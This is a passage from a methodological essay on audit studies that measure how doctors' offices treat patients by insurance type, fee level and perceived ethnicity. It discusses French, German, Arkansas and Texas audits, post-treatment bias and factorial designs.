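The smaller gap in the later test may reflect the merger, which replaced two schemes with one and gave former ACS members the same benefits as CMU-C members, or a change in the specialties tested. Unfamiliarity with the schemes can't fully explain the earlier penalty, because CMU-C was already the better-known programme and still carried a penalty of 8.5 points in 2019. The later test covered different doctors, namely general practitioners, paediatricians and ophthalmologists. In 2019, the penalty was nearly three times as large among psychiatrists as among dentists, so the change of specialties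 alone could plausibly have removed much of the gap. Separating these explanations would require testing the same specialties before and after a merger.

The 2022 test could at least detect a disadvantage. Its patients with AME, a programme for foreigners without residence permits, were between 14% and 36% less likely than reference patients to get an appointment with a general practitioner.

### Changing the fee while the label stays the same

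The 2019 French test also provides evidence about fees, because French doctors work under two sets of rules. Sector 1 doctors charge everyone the nationally agreed fee, so a CMU-C patient brings in as much as any other. Sector 2 doctors set their own fees but cannot charge patients with CMU-C or ACS above the national fee. Some Sector 2 doctors have signed OPTAM, an agreement to limit their extra charges in return for an annual bonus and better payment for visits at the standard fee. These doctors have a financial reason to accept patients with CMU-C or ACS.

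The table gives the estimated penalties for gynaecologists and psychiatrists. (Dentists are almost all in sector 1.) The last row is approximate because it was calculated by adding the estimated effect of OPTAM to the row above it.

| | Penalty for CMU-C | Penalty for ACS |
|---|---|---|
| **Sector 1, no OPTAM agreement** | 10.3 points | 14.8 points |
| **Sector 2, no OPTAM agreement** | 19.1 points | 24.0 points |
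| **Sector 2, with OPTAM agreement** | about 6 points | about 6 points |

The first row shows a substantial penalty even where the fee is the same for every patient, so something other than the fee must cause it, whether paperwork, slow payment or beliefs about the patients. The penalty is about 9 points larger where accepting the patient means giving up income. A simpler model that leaves out OPTAM puts the difference nearer 6 points, with weaker statistical support. But doctors choose whether to sign OPTAM, so this comparison isn't an experiment, and those who sign may have been more willing to see poorer patients anyway.

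A change in the law avoids that problem because it alters the fee for doctors who didn't ask for the change. The Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, temporarily raised Medicaid's primary care fees by about 73% on average, to the level of Medicare, the public insurance for older people. *Study: The doctor is more likely to see you now*, an article on the insurance guide healthinsurance.org, describes an audit in ten states by Daniel Polsky's team at the University of Pennsylvania. Medicaid callers got appointments 58.7% of the time before the increase and 66.4% after it. The gap between Medicaid and private callers was widest in the states that had started with the lowest Medicaid fees.

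The programme kept its name throughout, and schedulers had no obvious reason to view its enrollees differently, so the 7.7-point rise is decent evidence that fees matter. The rise is a little over a quarter of the nearly 27-point gap that Penn LDI reported for ten states in 2012–13.

Fees may explain more than a quarter of the gap. Medicare usually pays less than private insurers, so the increase didn't make the fees equal. The higher fees also lasted only until the end of 2014, and an office might not change its policy on new patients for two years of extra income. But a comparison of two periods also includes the effects of anything else that changed between them. Werbeck, Wübker and Ziebarth (2021), in *Cream Skimming by Health Care Providers and Inequality in Health Care Access*, classify Polsky's study as measuring only an association, though they cite two economic studies with stronger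 designs that also suggest the increase improved access.

Their own audit was in Germany, where switching the payer changes fewer other things than in the United States. None of Germany's 110 public sickness funds or 44 private insurers use networks. Fee schedules are uniform within each group, so it hardly matters which insurer within a group a caller names. Private fees for outpatient care are, on average, more than twice the public fees.

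Between April 2017 and May 2018, one caller phoned 991 specialist practices in 36 counties to ask about an allergy test, a hearing test or a gastroscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera). She called each practice twice, at least two weeks apart, once as a privately insured patient and once as a publicly insured one, in random order. Practices were 4% more likely to offer the privately insured patient an appointment. When both patients got an appointment, the publicly insured patient waited more than twice as long, on average 13 weekdays longer.

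The 4% figure excludes 43 practices that treat only private patients, which Werbeck and colleagues dropped as irrelevant to the experiment. Excluding them is defensible if the question is how practices open to both groups behave. But a publicly insured patient calling practices from the phone book would be refused by these too, and counting those refusals would widen the gap by about five points.

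Werbeck and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that specialists choose patients by profitability. But a practice can also infer other things about a patient from private insurance. In the survey data they present, privately insured Germans earn about twice as much in gross wages (€4,708 a month against €2,403) and report fewer health problems. A practice might prefer them for either reason, regardless of the fee.

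A patient's insurance suggests the same income and health whichever of the three examinations she wants, but the difference in fees varies a lot by examination. If the gap in access grows with the difference in fees, beliefs about the patient can't be the only cause. Werbeck and colleagues report this pattern, with smaller gaps in access where the fees are closer together.

How convincing this is depends on how one measures the gap. The next table puts the fees they list beside the waits, in working days, from *Waiting times for elective treatments according to insurance status*, the earlier German audit from 2006. (In that audit, the allergy test came with a lung function test.)

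| | Public fee | Private fee | Public wait, 2006 | Private wait, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Allergy test** | €49 | €184 | 26.0 days | 8.4 days |
| **Gastroscopy** | €89 | €204 | 36.7 days | 11.9 days |
| **Hearing test** | €16 | €23 | 6.8 days | 2.2 days |

The gap in days is by far the smallest for the hearing test, which also has the smallest difference in fees. But the public patient waited about 3.1 times as long for all three examinations, so the relative gap doesn't vary with the fee. The hearing test's gap is small in days because everybody has a short wait for it. A team that wants to use fees in this way should decide before it starts whether the theory predicts a difference in days or a ratio. A different kind of specialist also performs each examination, and each kind may schedule patients differently.

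### Whether the patient can pay

Audits can use uninsured patients to separate the risk of non-payment from network checks and claims paperwork, since neither applies to them. That leaves concern about payment and whatever the office assumes about people without insurance.

*Medicaid Patients Face Biggest Gap in Health Care Access, Study Shows*, from the University of Virginia School of Law, reports on a lecture in which Helen Levy of the University of Michigan described a paired audit. Callers said they had been to an emergency department with pneumonia, high blood pressure or a complicated pregnancy and needed an appointment within a week. They completed two calls to each of 430 clinics in nine cities, changing only the insurance. Privately insured callers obtained an appointment 65% of the time and Medicaid callers 35%. Uninsured callers who could pay for the visit did about as well as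 privately insured ones, but those who said they had only $20 fell 29 percentage points behind.

A clinic might take either kind of uninsured caller's lack of insurance as a sign of poverty, but only the ability to pay made a large difference. Clinics therefore seem to care far more about whether uninsured patients can pay than about what a lack of insurance implies about them.

The result doesn't apply directly to Medicaid. The state will pay for a Medicaid patient, though less than a private insurer would, and perhaps late and after a dispute. A caller with $20 offers only an uncertain promise of the rest. The gap for Medicaid callers was almost the same size as the gap for callers with $20, but the causes may differ. Levy also said that doctors had told her they disliked Medicaid patients for missing appointments and ignoring advice. Raising the fee would not change that belief about the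 patients.

### Which plan stands for private insurance?

When a caller says they have private insurance, the receptionist will ask which insurer, and often which plan. Each plan type, meaning a particular product within a payer category, has its own network, fees and paperwork. If a team uses one private plan throughout, the payer gap will include the effects of that plan's particular features.

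The obstetric audit in South Florida used two private insurers, and its results show that the choice of insurer can change the measured difference in waits. UnitedHealthcare was accepted by 97.2% of offices, Cigna by 98.6% and Medicaid by 45.1%, so either private insurer would have given about the same gap in acceptance. At the 31 offices that accepted all three, however, the average wait was 12.7 business days with UnitedHealthcare, 17 with Medicaid and about 20 with Cigna. A team using only UnitedHealthcare would have reported that Medicaid patients wait about four days longer than privately insured patients, while a team using only Cigna would have reported that they wait about three days less, although chance could explain that three-day difference.

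Even the difference between Cigna and UnitedHealthcare may partly be a difference between callers. *Accessibility to Obstetric Care in South Florida Based on Insurance* explains that a different researcher called for each insurer so that staff would not recognize a voice. Offices also kept asking which Cigna plan the patient had, since many accepted only some of them, but the callers could say only that the plan came through their job.

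The healthinsurance.org article objects more broadly that audits often compare Medicaid with brand-name private coverage, whereas the private policies sold to people with low incomes tend to be less generous. If so, the usual gap overstates what a Medicaid patient would gain from the private insurance they could realistically get.

Arkansas allows a fairer comparison. When the state extended Medicaid to more adults in 2014, it used Medicaid money to buy most of them private plans on the insurance marketplace, and placed only those with serious health needs in traditional Medicaid. In the Arkansas Center for Health Improvement's *Arkansas Works Simulated 'Secret Shopper' Patient and Provider Practice Survey Report* (2018), trained actors asked primary care practices for a first appointment with one kind of coverage or the other. At the 347 practices that both groups of callers reached, 57.3%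 of the callers with marketplace plans got an appointment, compared with 30.3% of the Medicaid callers. Because the state was buying these private plans for people with low incomes, the prestige of employer plans can't be the main reason for the 27-point gap.

A scheduler who heard the name of a private insurer may not have realised that public money was paying for the plan, so the label changed along with the fee and the network.

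Each actor in the audit also represented only one payer, which broke a rule from the previous section. The three callers with private plans gave ages of 29, 30 and 37, and the three with Medicaid gave 38, 45 and 56. Callers mentioned their coverage only when asked, which allows a rough check. At the 157 practices that asked both callers about coverage before deciding, 68.8% of the privately insured callers and 13.4% of the Medicaid callers got an appointment. At the other 190 practices, the rates were 47.9% and 44.2%. If the callers' ages or voices had produced the gap, it should have appeared at these practices too.

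The check is imperfect, since 115 of the 190 practices did ask one of the two callers, and 24 of the Medicaid callers at those practices were unsuccessful because of their coverage. But it makes the callers an unlikely explanation for a 55-point gap elsewhere.

Recording a caller only as "refused" can hide why they didn't get an appointment. At the 157 practices that asked both callers, 136 Medicaid callers did not get one. Practices told 47 of them that they didn't accept the caller's coverage, 43 that they had no room for new Medicaid patients, and 19 that the caller had to call Medicaid first or get Medicaid to assign them to the practice. A programme rule stopped those 19, and a higher fee would not have helped them.

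A team can reduce its dependence on any one plan by using several for each payer and assigning them to offices at random. Suppose offices accept a chosen private plan *a* points more often than the average private plan, and a chosen Medicaid plan *b* points more often than the average Medicaid plan. If *P* is the gap between the averages, an audit with one plan on each side measures

$$G = P + a - b$$

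however many offices it calls. If plans within a payer typically differ from their average by 10 points, the error from the choice of plans will typically be about 14 points. With four plans on each side, it falls to about 7. The team should weight the plans by how many people have them, or a small plan that few offices accept will count as much as the largest one in the state.

The team also needs to decide how to handle provider networks. Before calling, it can check which offices each plan lists as members, then report the gap both for all offices and for those in both networks. The gap across all offices describes what patients encounter when they call around, while the gap among offices in both networks is closer to how an office treats patients it has already agreed to see. The two can differ greatly, as the contrast between enrolled and unenrolled dentists in Cook County suggests.

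### When the office asks for a member number

Some calls end before the office has decided anything, because the scheduler asks for the number on the insurance card and the fictitious patient doesn't have one. If this happens equally often for both payers, the main effect is lost data, but if it happens more often for one, it can bias the estimated gap between them.

Take 100 offices, of which 80 would accept the private patient and 40 the Medicaid patient. The true gap is 40 points. Now suppose that 20 offices demand a member number from the Medicaid caller only, and won't continue without it. The team can count those calls as refusals, leave them out, or leave out both calls to the office. The measured gap depends on that choice and on which offices make the demand:

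| | Count as refusals | Leave out the lost call | Leave out both calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The 20 offices are typical** | 48 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| **All 20 would have accepted both patients** | 60 points | 55 points | 50 points |

In the first row, 8 of the 20 offices with lost calls would have accepted the Medicaid patient. Counting all 20 as refusals lowers the Medicaid rate from 40% to 32%, while leaving them out keeps it at 40%. In the second row, all the lost calls would have succeeded. Only 20 of the remaining 80 offices (25%) accept the Medicaid patient, and every method overstates the gap.

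The second row is probably closer to the truth. An office that never takes Medicaid doesn't need a member number, because it can refuse as soon as the caller mentions Medicaid. Offices that ask for the number are more likely to be considering taking the patient. If they asked only privately insured callers, the same reasoning would apply in reverse and the measured gap would be too small.

Inventing an insurance number is a poor solution because an office that looks it up will find no such member. The Arkansas callers used much the same method as Rhodes and colleagues had in several states between 2012 and 2014. They said they didn't have the card with them and offered to bring it to the visit. Even so, among the 157 practices that asked both callers about coverage, a demand for an insurance or Social Security number ended nine Medicaid calls and six private-insurance calls.

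The Arkansas Center for Health Improvement judged that these demands were too rare to affect its findings, and we can check this by calculating the gap under the two most extreme assumptions. If all nine Medicaid callers would have got an appointment and none of the six private callers would have, the gap falls from 55 points to 50. If all six private callers would have got one and none of the Medicaid callers would have, it rises to 59. The conclusion holds in both cases, but only because the gap was so large. In an audit with a gap of five points, nine lost calls could have accounted for the entire difference.

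## What does a scheduler assume about insurance when the profile does not state it?

The Arkansas callers mentioned their coverage only when a practice asked, and 75 of the 347 practices asked neither caller before deciding. Schedulers at those practices may have ignored insurance or guessed it from the caller's voice, age or name. If they guessed, they were responding to a payer that the team had not chosen.

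### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a name to the condition that fails when people guess like this. An experiment is information equivalent if changing the stated trait doesn't change what people believe about the unstated ones. For an audit of the payer, the condition for scheduler *i* is

$$B_i(\text{Medicaid}) = B_i(\text{private})$$

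where *B* stands for the scheduler's beliefs about everything the profile leaves out, such as the patient's ethnicity or the chance that she will turn up. If the two sides differ, the audit still measures the effect of saying "Medicaid", but part of that effect comes from the other beliefs. Randomisation doesn't help, because the word triggers the same beliefs at every office.

Dafoe and colleagues tested the condition on 3,080 Americans, who read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. In the version with the fewest details, the two groups differed on all ten background facts they had to guess. Those who read about a democracy thought the country was richer and more likely to be mostly White and Christian and to be an American ally. Dafoe and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which people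 know roughly which traits go together, so learning one changes their estimate of the others.

By the same reasoning, a scheduler can infer race from insurance, or insurance from race. White residents were 42% of the Texas population but only 21% of its Medicaid enrollees, according to figures cited by Wisniewski and Walker. A scheduler who knows this and hears "Medicaid" should halve her estimate of the chance that the patient is White. If a share *m* of all Texans have Medicaid, the share is 0.21*m*/0.42 = 0.5*m* among White Texans and 0.79*m*/0.58 = 1.36*m* among everyone else. If she instead hears only a name and learns from it that the patient isn't White, she should consider Medicaid about 2.7 times as likely as she would for a White patient.

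A guess like this could produce a sizeable gap between callers. *Are you accepting new patients?* (Leech, Irby-Shasanmi and Mitchell, 2019) reports that public insurance covered 60.4% of Black children and 25.1% of White children in 2014. Suppose schedulers assume Medicaid at these rates and treat those callers exactly like callers who say they have it. If Medicaid lowers the chance of an appointment by 27 percentage points, roughly the gap in the 2012–13 primary care audits, Black families would get appointments about 10 points less often than White families (0.35 × 27), even if race affected scheduling in no other way.

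No one seems to have measured directly what schedulers infer from a stated payer. Some inferences are unavoidable, since people usually need a low income to qualify for Medicaid. But neither ethnicity nor reliability is a condition of having Medicaid, so a team can at least try to keep schedulers' beliefs about them equal across the paired profiles.

### Seven callers and 804 offices in Texas

Wisniewski and Walker designed their audit to find out what schedulers ask when a caller volunteers almost no information. They drew primary care offices at random from the state's register of physicians and recruited seven women aged 18 to 29. Each woman invented a name that she felt signalled her ethnicity, for instance by combining one cousin's first name with another's surname. She gave only that name and asked for the next available appointment as a new patient. If the scheduler asked about insurance,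 she said she had none and would pay for the visit herself.

The audit was not paired, so different callers reached different offices. Schedulers answered 804 calls:

| | White callers | Black callers | Hispanic callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of callers** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Calls answered** | 299 | 215 | 290 |
| **Scheduler asked about insurance** | 38.5% | 80.9% | 63.1% |
| **Scheduler offered an appointment** | 56.2% | 88.4% | 77.2% |
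| **Mean wait, if offered** | 8.6 days | 12.2 days | 11.2 days |

After adjusting for the offices and their locations, Wisniewski and Walker estimate that schedulers asked Black callers about insurance 44.0 percentage points more often than White callers (95% interval 36.2 to 51.8), and Hispanic callers 25.3 points more often (17.1 to 33.5). The university's press release, *Study shows black and Hispanic patients face longer waits* (Scofield, 2020), reported these differences as "44% more likely" and "25% more likely", which understates both. Based on the rates in the table, schedulers were 110% more likely to ask Black callers and 64% more likely to ask Hispanic callers than White callers.

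Black callers received appointment offers 32.2 percentage points more often than White callers, and Hispanic callers 21.1 points more often. But before any adjustment, their appointments were later than White callers' by 3.7 days for Black callers (0.6 to 6.7) and 2.6 days for Hispanic callers (−0.5 to 5.8), though the delay for Hispanic callers could be due to chance.

Surprisingly, the groups who were asked more about insurance also got more appointments, even though they answered that they had none. Wisniewski and Walker suggest that schedulers were screening for Medicaid. A caller who said she would pay for the visit herself had ruled Medicaid out, and an earlier field experiment in Texas had found that offices treated uninsured and privately insured patients about equally but made fewer offers to Medicaid patients. If they are right, the result depends heavily on which payer the team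 told callers to give. If callers had answered "Medicaid", the same question might have reduced the number of appointments offered to Black and Hispanic callers.

### Why controlling for the question does not isolate discrimination

When Wisniewski and Walker controlled for whether the scheduler had asked about insurance, along with the offices and the timing of the calls, the offer gap fell sharply, to 4.7 points for Black callers (−4.7 to 14.2) and 4.9 points for Hispanic callers (−3.3 to 13.2). This drop does not establish that insurance explained the whole gap, and schedulers may also have responded to ethnicity in other ways.

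The question was itself a result of the caller's perceived ethnicity. Statisticians call such a variable post-treatment because it arises after the treatment and partly because of it. Controlling for a post-treatment variable is a common mistake. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (2019) reports that 46.7% of the experimental articles in leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014 did so.

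The control therefore removes part of what the audit was meant to measure. If a scheduler questions a caller because she sounds Black, and her answer changes the outcome, then perceived race caused a difference in treatment.

The control also compares different kinds of offices. Imagine 100 offices that make offers to Black and White callers at exactly the same rate, but differ in whom they ask about insurance:

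| Offices | Ask White callers | Ask Black callers | Offer rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40** | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| **40** | No | Yes | 60% |
| **20** | No | No | 30% |

Both groups get offers 66% of the time. Among callers who got the question, White callers, who all come from the first row, get offers 90% of the time, while Black callers, who come from the first two rows, get them 75% of the time. Among callers who didn't get the question, the rates are 50% for White callers and 30% for Black callers. A researcher who controls for the question would find that Black callers do 15 to 20 points worse, even though no office treats them worse. If we reverse the offer rates in the table, the false gap favours Black callers. So the small gap left in the Texas data could arise with no direct response to ethnicity, or with a real one that this error hides.

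Callers who were asked about insurance were 50.7 percentage points more likely to receive an offer. If that difference applied equally to all three groups, White callers who weren't asked would have received offers only about 37% of the time. Schedulers presumably didn't assume that most of these women had Medicaid. A simpler explanation is that many schedulers ask about insurance as a step in booking, after deciding there is room. In that case, the question results from the decision to offer an appointment and can't explain it.

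The results for waits have a similar problem. Among callers who were asked about insurance, Black callers waited 7.0 days longer than White callers (1.8 to 12.3), with the other controls included. This is weaker evidence of discrimination than it appears, even though all these callers had disclosed the same insurance status, because the comparison conditions on two outcomes of perceived race, being asked about insurance and being offered an appointment. Coppock (2019), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, warns about this in audits that analyse the quality of a response, which exists only when there is a response.

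The unadjusted waits show how much this could matter. Suppose every office that would accept a White caller would also accept a Black caller and give her the same date, with a mean wait of 8.6 days. Suppose another 32% of offices accept only the Black caller, with a mean wait of about 18.5 days. The average wait for Black callers would then be 12.2 days, as in the table, even though no office gave a Black caller a later date than a White caller. Busy offices might well have long waits and be selective about new patients. An audit can avoid the problem by using an outcome that exists for every call, such as whether the scheduler offered an appointment within 14 days, and counting every refusal as a "no".

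Hispanic callers phoned about 75 minutes later in the day than White callers on average, and each later hour was associated with a 1.2-day longer wait. After Wisniewski and Walker adjusted for the timing of calls, the difference in waits between Hispanic and White callers shrank to 0.2 days.

The other limit is that two or three women represented each group. Suppose schedulers ask some women about insurance more often than others for reasons unrelated to ethnicity, and these personal differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then the difference between the average of two callers and the average of three has a standard error of

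$$10 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 9 \text{ points}$$

however many calls each woman makes. That gives a margin of about 18 points either way, compared with 8 in the published interval for Black callers, which treats the calls as independent. A 44-point gap would survive, but several of the smaller differences would be doubtful. There is some sign that the callers did differ. By the published counts, schedulers asked 86 of the 299 White callers the reason for their visit and none of the 290 Hispanic callers. It is hard to believe that ethnicity alone explains a zero, and the callers may have conducted or recorded the calls differently.

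The audit provides good evidence that schedulers in Texas asked these Black and Hispanic callers about insurance more often, but much weaker evidence about why the offers and waits differed.

### Wrong guesses about public insurance

Leech and colleagues earlier tried to separate a name from an accent. Between February and May 2012, their callers phoned paediatric and family practices around the United States to ask whether they were accepting new patients. The callers completed 205 pairs of calls, making both calls to an office within 48 hours of each other and in random order.

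All the callers were Black women, but listeners to recordings consistently described some of them as Black and others as White. In the name test, women who sounded White used a name like Keisha Jackson in one call and a name like Emily Adams in the other. In the accent test, both callers used names like Emily Adams or Sara Novak, but only one sounded Black. The list of offices came from Cigna's directory, and callers who had to name their insurer said Cigna.

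The name and the accent seemed to have different effects. A Black name lowered the odds of being told that the office was accepting patients (odds ratio 0.36, 95% interval 0.13 to 0.99). A Black accent made schedulers more likely to ask a question before answering (34% of calls, compared with 20% of the matching calls). The result for names is uncertain because the published acceptance rates (75% for Black names and 62% for the others) point the opposite way from the odds ratio, presumably because of a misprint in one of them.

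Schedulers asked about insurance in 57% of calls whether or not the caller gave a sign of being Black, unlike in Texas, where the gap was large. But they were more likely to ask callers with a Black name or accent whether the child had Medicaid or CHIP. Every child was presented as having private insurance, so any scheduler who assumed the child had Medicaid or CHIP was wrong.

This question came up in only 12 calls in the study by Leech and colleagues. The published figures imply that nine of these calls came from callers with a Black name or accent and three from the others, so Black callers got the question three times as often. Leech and colleagues describe them as seven times as likely to get it, but seven is an odds ratio. In seven pairs only the Black caller got the question, and in one pair only the other caller did. If both were equally likely to get it, a split at least that uneven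 would happen about 7% of the time. We would expect this pattern if schedulers infer public insurance from race, but 12 calls are too few to establish that they do.

Counting how often schedulers ask about insurance also misses those who assume a child has Medicaid and say the practice is full without asking. To detect those assumptions, a team has to vary what it tells schedulers.

### Stating the payer and other facts

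To keep schedulers from guessing about insurance, both callers can name their payer in the first sentence. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) explain how giving a fact to some participants and withholding it from others can identify a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of one trait while another is held at a known value. In an audit of names, this would be the effect of the name when every scheduler knows that the patient has, say, Blue Cross. If the gap between names is 15 points when nobody mentions insurance and 5 when both callers mention Blue Cross, knowing the payer has removed 10 points of the gap.

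Stating the payer early matters even more when the payer is the trait under test. Suppose callers name the payer only when asked, 60% of offices ask, and the payer gap at those offices is 40 points. If the other 40% treat the two callers alike because they never learn that the payers differ, the measured gap across all offices is 24 points.

Stating insurance at the start makes the call less natural. A patient who does so may seem to expect a refusal, or may prompt a scheduler to check a rule she would otherwise have ignored. The team also loses its measure of which patients schedulers ask about insurance, and differences in that measure were the clearest finding in Texas. It could keep the measure at some offices by having callers state the payer at a random half and wait for the question at the rest.

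A scheduler may act on a guess about insurance even if the caller states it in the first sentence. Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos (2024), in *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry*, point out that politicians see the sender's name before they open an email, but learn other details only if they open it. A detail in the body can't correct a guess by someone who never opens the email. On the phone, schedulers hear the caller's accent first, and some may hang up before they hear the word "Medicaid". Dropping those calls from the analysis would again condition on a result of the accent.

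For emails, Leavitt and Rivera-Burgos suggest putting the extra detail in the subject line, or writing a message that people are equally likely to open no matter who sends it. They note that putting the detail in the subject line can be unnatural. An online booking form avoids the difficulty if the office receives all the fields together.

Naming the payer stops schedulers from guessing it, but they can still use it to guess other things about the patient. To limit this, a team can state more background in both calls, for example that the patient has a car and can come at any time. Dafoe and colleagues found that this approach, which they call covariate control, mostly works for the facts stated and others closely related to them. In one of their experiments, people judged a welfare applicant named either Emily or Latoya. Adding an assessment of the applicant as a worker reduced the differences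 in what people assumed about her work history and criminal record. Their assumptions about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child still differed by name.

Extra facts also make a profile less believable. A Medicaid patient who mentions her high salary will puzzle a scheduler, who may suspect a mistake. They can also strengthen an inference about some other detail. If nearly all the Medicaid patients in a ZIP code are Hispanic and few of the privately insured ones are, giving that ZIP code in both calls makes "Medicaid" a stronger hint of ethnicity.

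Dafoe and colleagues got the best results by giving a reason for the trait that was unrelated to the background. In one version of the nuclear weapons story, a country remained a democracy or became a dictatorship depending on whether its president survived a shooting. Readers of this version differed much less in what they assumed about the country. A caller could similarly explain a change of private insurer by saying that her employer had switched. It is much harder to invent an accident that gives one of two otherwise identical patients Medicaid, because eligibility depends on income.

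### Asking other people what a profile suggests

Teams can pretest whole profiles the way they pretest names, by asking other people what each one suggests. Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, combined ratings of names with an audit. In October 2018, they emailed 4,460 state legislators under 12 names, asking for help registering to vote. The following month, 446 online workers in the United States each rated at least one of the names, judging the person's likely race, sex, class and citizenship.

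Names that gave the same impression of race could give very different impressions of class. About 85% of raters thought Tyreke Brown was Black, and the same share thought Jamal Gaines was. But 20% thought Brown was working class, compared with 45% for Gaines. An audit that used only one of these names would have combined race with an impression of class that depended on the name chosen.

Legislators' reply rate was also about 3 points lower when the share of raters who saw a name as low in socioeconomic status was 10 points higher. The estimate hardly changed when Landgrave and Weller allowed for perceived race. This is decent evidence that names convey information about more than ethnicity, though with only 12 names, one or two unusual ones could have a large influence. Other researchers disagree about how much class matters. PoliSciData's *Racial Names Mostly Signal Race, Not Socioeconomic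 Clues* summarises a study that reached that conclusion.

The pretest for an insurance audit should ask raters about the payer. The team could play some raters a recorded opening that leaves out the insurance, and ask how likely the patient is to have Medicaid. Other raters would hear the version that states the payer, and estimate the patient's ethnicity, distance from the clinic and chance of keeping the appointment. Each rater should hear only one version, because comparing the two could reveal the purpose of the pretest.

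Measuring what people assume from a profile takes more raters than teams might expect. Landgrave and Weller had about 65 ratings per name, which gives a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points on the difference between two names. Reducing that margin to 10 points takes about 190 ratings per profile, and reducing it to 5 points takes nearly 770.

The raters may also think differently from the people in the audit. Landgrave and Weller tried to ask legislators what they inferred from names, but the legislators wouldn't answer questions about race. The online workers were less often Republican and more often female than the legislators, though neither trait much affected how they judged race or class. People who have worked at a clinic's front desk would be better judges of an insurance profile, but they are harder to recruit. A direct question may also prompt them to form a belief they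 would not have formed during a busy morning of calls.

If the pretest finds a difference, the team can revise the profiles and test them again. If a difference remains, the team can still use the raters' answers to make a rough estimate of the bias. Suppose the raters think the Medicaid patient is 15 points more likely to miss the visit, and other evidence suggests that each extra point of expected no-show risk lowers the chance of an appointment by 0.4 points. About 6 points of the payer gap would come from beliefs about reliability.

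## How does a factorial design separate the payer from its proxies?

Holding a proxy fixed measures how offices treat the two payers at one value of that proxy. It doesn't tell the team whether the gap would be the same in another ZIP code or another language, or how much the proxy matters in its own right. A factorial design answers both questions by varying the payer and the proxies independently, so that every level of one trait occurs with every level of the others. (A level is one of the values a trait can take, such as private or Medicaid.)

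### Two traits and four profiles

Take an invented audit in which every office offers an appointment and the outcome is the wait. The patient has private insurance or Medicaid, and lives in a high-income or a low-income ZIP code. The average waits, in days, are:

| | High-income ZIP | Low-income ZIP |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | 10 | 16 |
| **Medicaid** | 11 | 19 |

A team with bundled profiles uses only two of these four patients, the privately insured one in the high-income ZIP and the Medicaid one in the low-income ZIP. It finds a 9-day gap but can't tell how much of it is due to Medicaid. With the other two profiles, the team can see that Medicaid adds 1 day in the high-income ZIP and 3 days in the low-income ZIP. The payer's main effect, which is its effect averaged over the levels of the other trait, is therefore 2 days. The low-income ZIP adds 6 days for privately insured patients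 and 8 for Medicaid patients, so its main effect is 7 days, which is most of the 9-day gap.

The payer effect is 2 days larger in the low-income ZIP than in the high-income one (3 − 1). This difference of differences is the interaction. Comparing ZIP effects gives the same result, since the ZIP effect is also 2 days larger for Medicaid patients (8 − 6).

The two main effects add up to the bundled gap, and they would do so whatever the four waits were. There are two ways to turn the first patient into the last. Changing the payer first adds 1 day and then changing the ZIP adds 8. Changing the ZIP first adds 6 days and then changing the payer adds 3. Both routes come to 9, and each main effect is the average of that trait's two steps. In symbols, let *w* be a wait, with *M* and *P* for the payer and *H* and *L* for the ZIP:

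$$\underbrace{\frac{(w_{MH}-w_{PH})+(w_{ML}-w_{PL})}{2}}_{\text{payer}} + \underbrace{\frac{(w_{PL}-w_{PH})+(w_{ML}-w_{MH})}{2}}_{\text{ZIP}} = w_{ML}-w_{PH}$$

The waits of the two mixed patients each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel.

Each main effect in this sum includes half of the interaction. Another way to reach the 9-day difference is to start with the privately insured patient in the high-income ZIP code and add 1 day for Medicaid, 6 for the low-income address and 2 for having both. Splitting the extra 2 days equally between the main effects is a convention, and so is giving the two ZIP codes equal weight. If nearly all Medicaid patients live in low-income ZIP codes, the payer effect they face is closer to 3 days than to 2.

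The theory for designs like this comes from Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*. It assumes that each office has a fixed response to every profile, although the researcher sees only the response to the profile the office receives. Each office therefore has its own payer effect, and the main effect is the average of these across offices. If the team assigns profiles to offices at random, the estimate of that average is unbiased even when some offices penalise Medicaid heavily and others not at all.

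Their argument requires two assumptions that an audit can violate. First, an office's response must not depend on which profiles other offices receive, which may fail when several offices share an operator. Second, a level must not have hidden versions. For example, "low-income ZIP" must mean the same set of addresses for both payers, or the address will again change with the insurance.

### One table, three sets of numbers

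Published effects can be hard to compare because researchers scale them differently. Dasgupta and colleagues define every effect as the average for half of the profiles minus the average for the other half. The interaction is then (10 + 19)/2 − (11 + 16)/2 = 1 day, which is half the difference of differences.

Regression adds two more versions. *On Randomization-based and Regression-based Inferences for 2^K Factorial Designs* (2016) shows that regression and the approach of Dasgupta and colleagues lead to equivalent inferences, even when some profiles have more observations than others. But the coefficients depend on how the team codes the levels. All of the following describe the same four waits:

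| | Difference of averages | Regression, levels coded −1 and +1 | Regression, levels coded 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payer** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **ZIP** | 7 | 3.5 | 6 |
| **Payer × ZIP** | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The two regressions give the same payer coefficient only by coincidence. It is half the main effect when the factors are coded −1 and +1, but when they are coded 0 and 1 it is the payer effect in the high-income ZIP alone, because that ZIP is coded 0. Reading either coefficient as the main effect would understate the payer's effect by half. From here on, "interaction" means the full difference of differences (2 days in this example) unless otherwise noted.

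### Five traits and 32 profiles

The patient can also have a White or a Hispanic name, speak English or Spanish, and call from a local or an out-of-state number. Five traits with two levels each make 2⁵ = 32 profiles. An audit that uses all 32 can estimate 31 separate effects: five main effects, ten two-way interactions, ten three-way, five four-way and one five-way.

Each request contributes to the estimate of every main effect, so covering all 32 profiles doesn't require 32 times as many calls. If a team makes 1,600 requests, each profile gets only 50, but the team estimates the payer effect by comparing all 800 Medicaid requests with all 800 private ones. The same requests also split 800 and 800 by ZIP, name, language and phone number.

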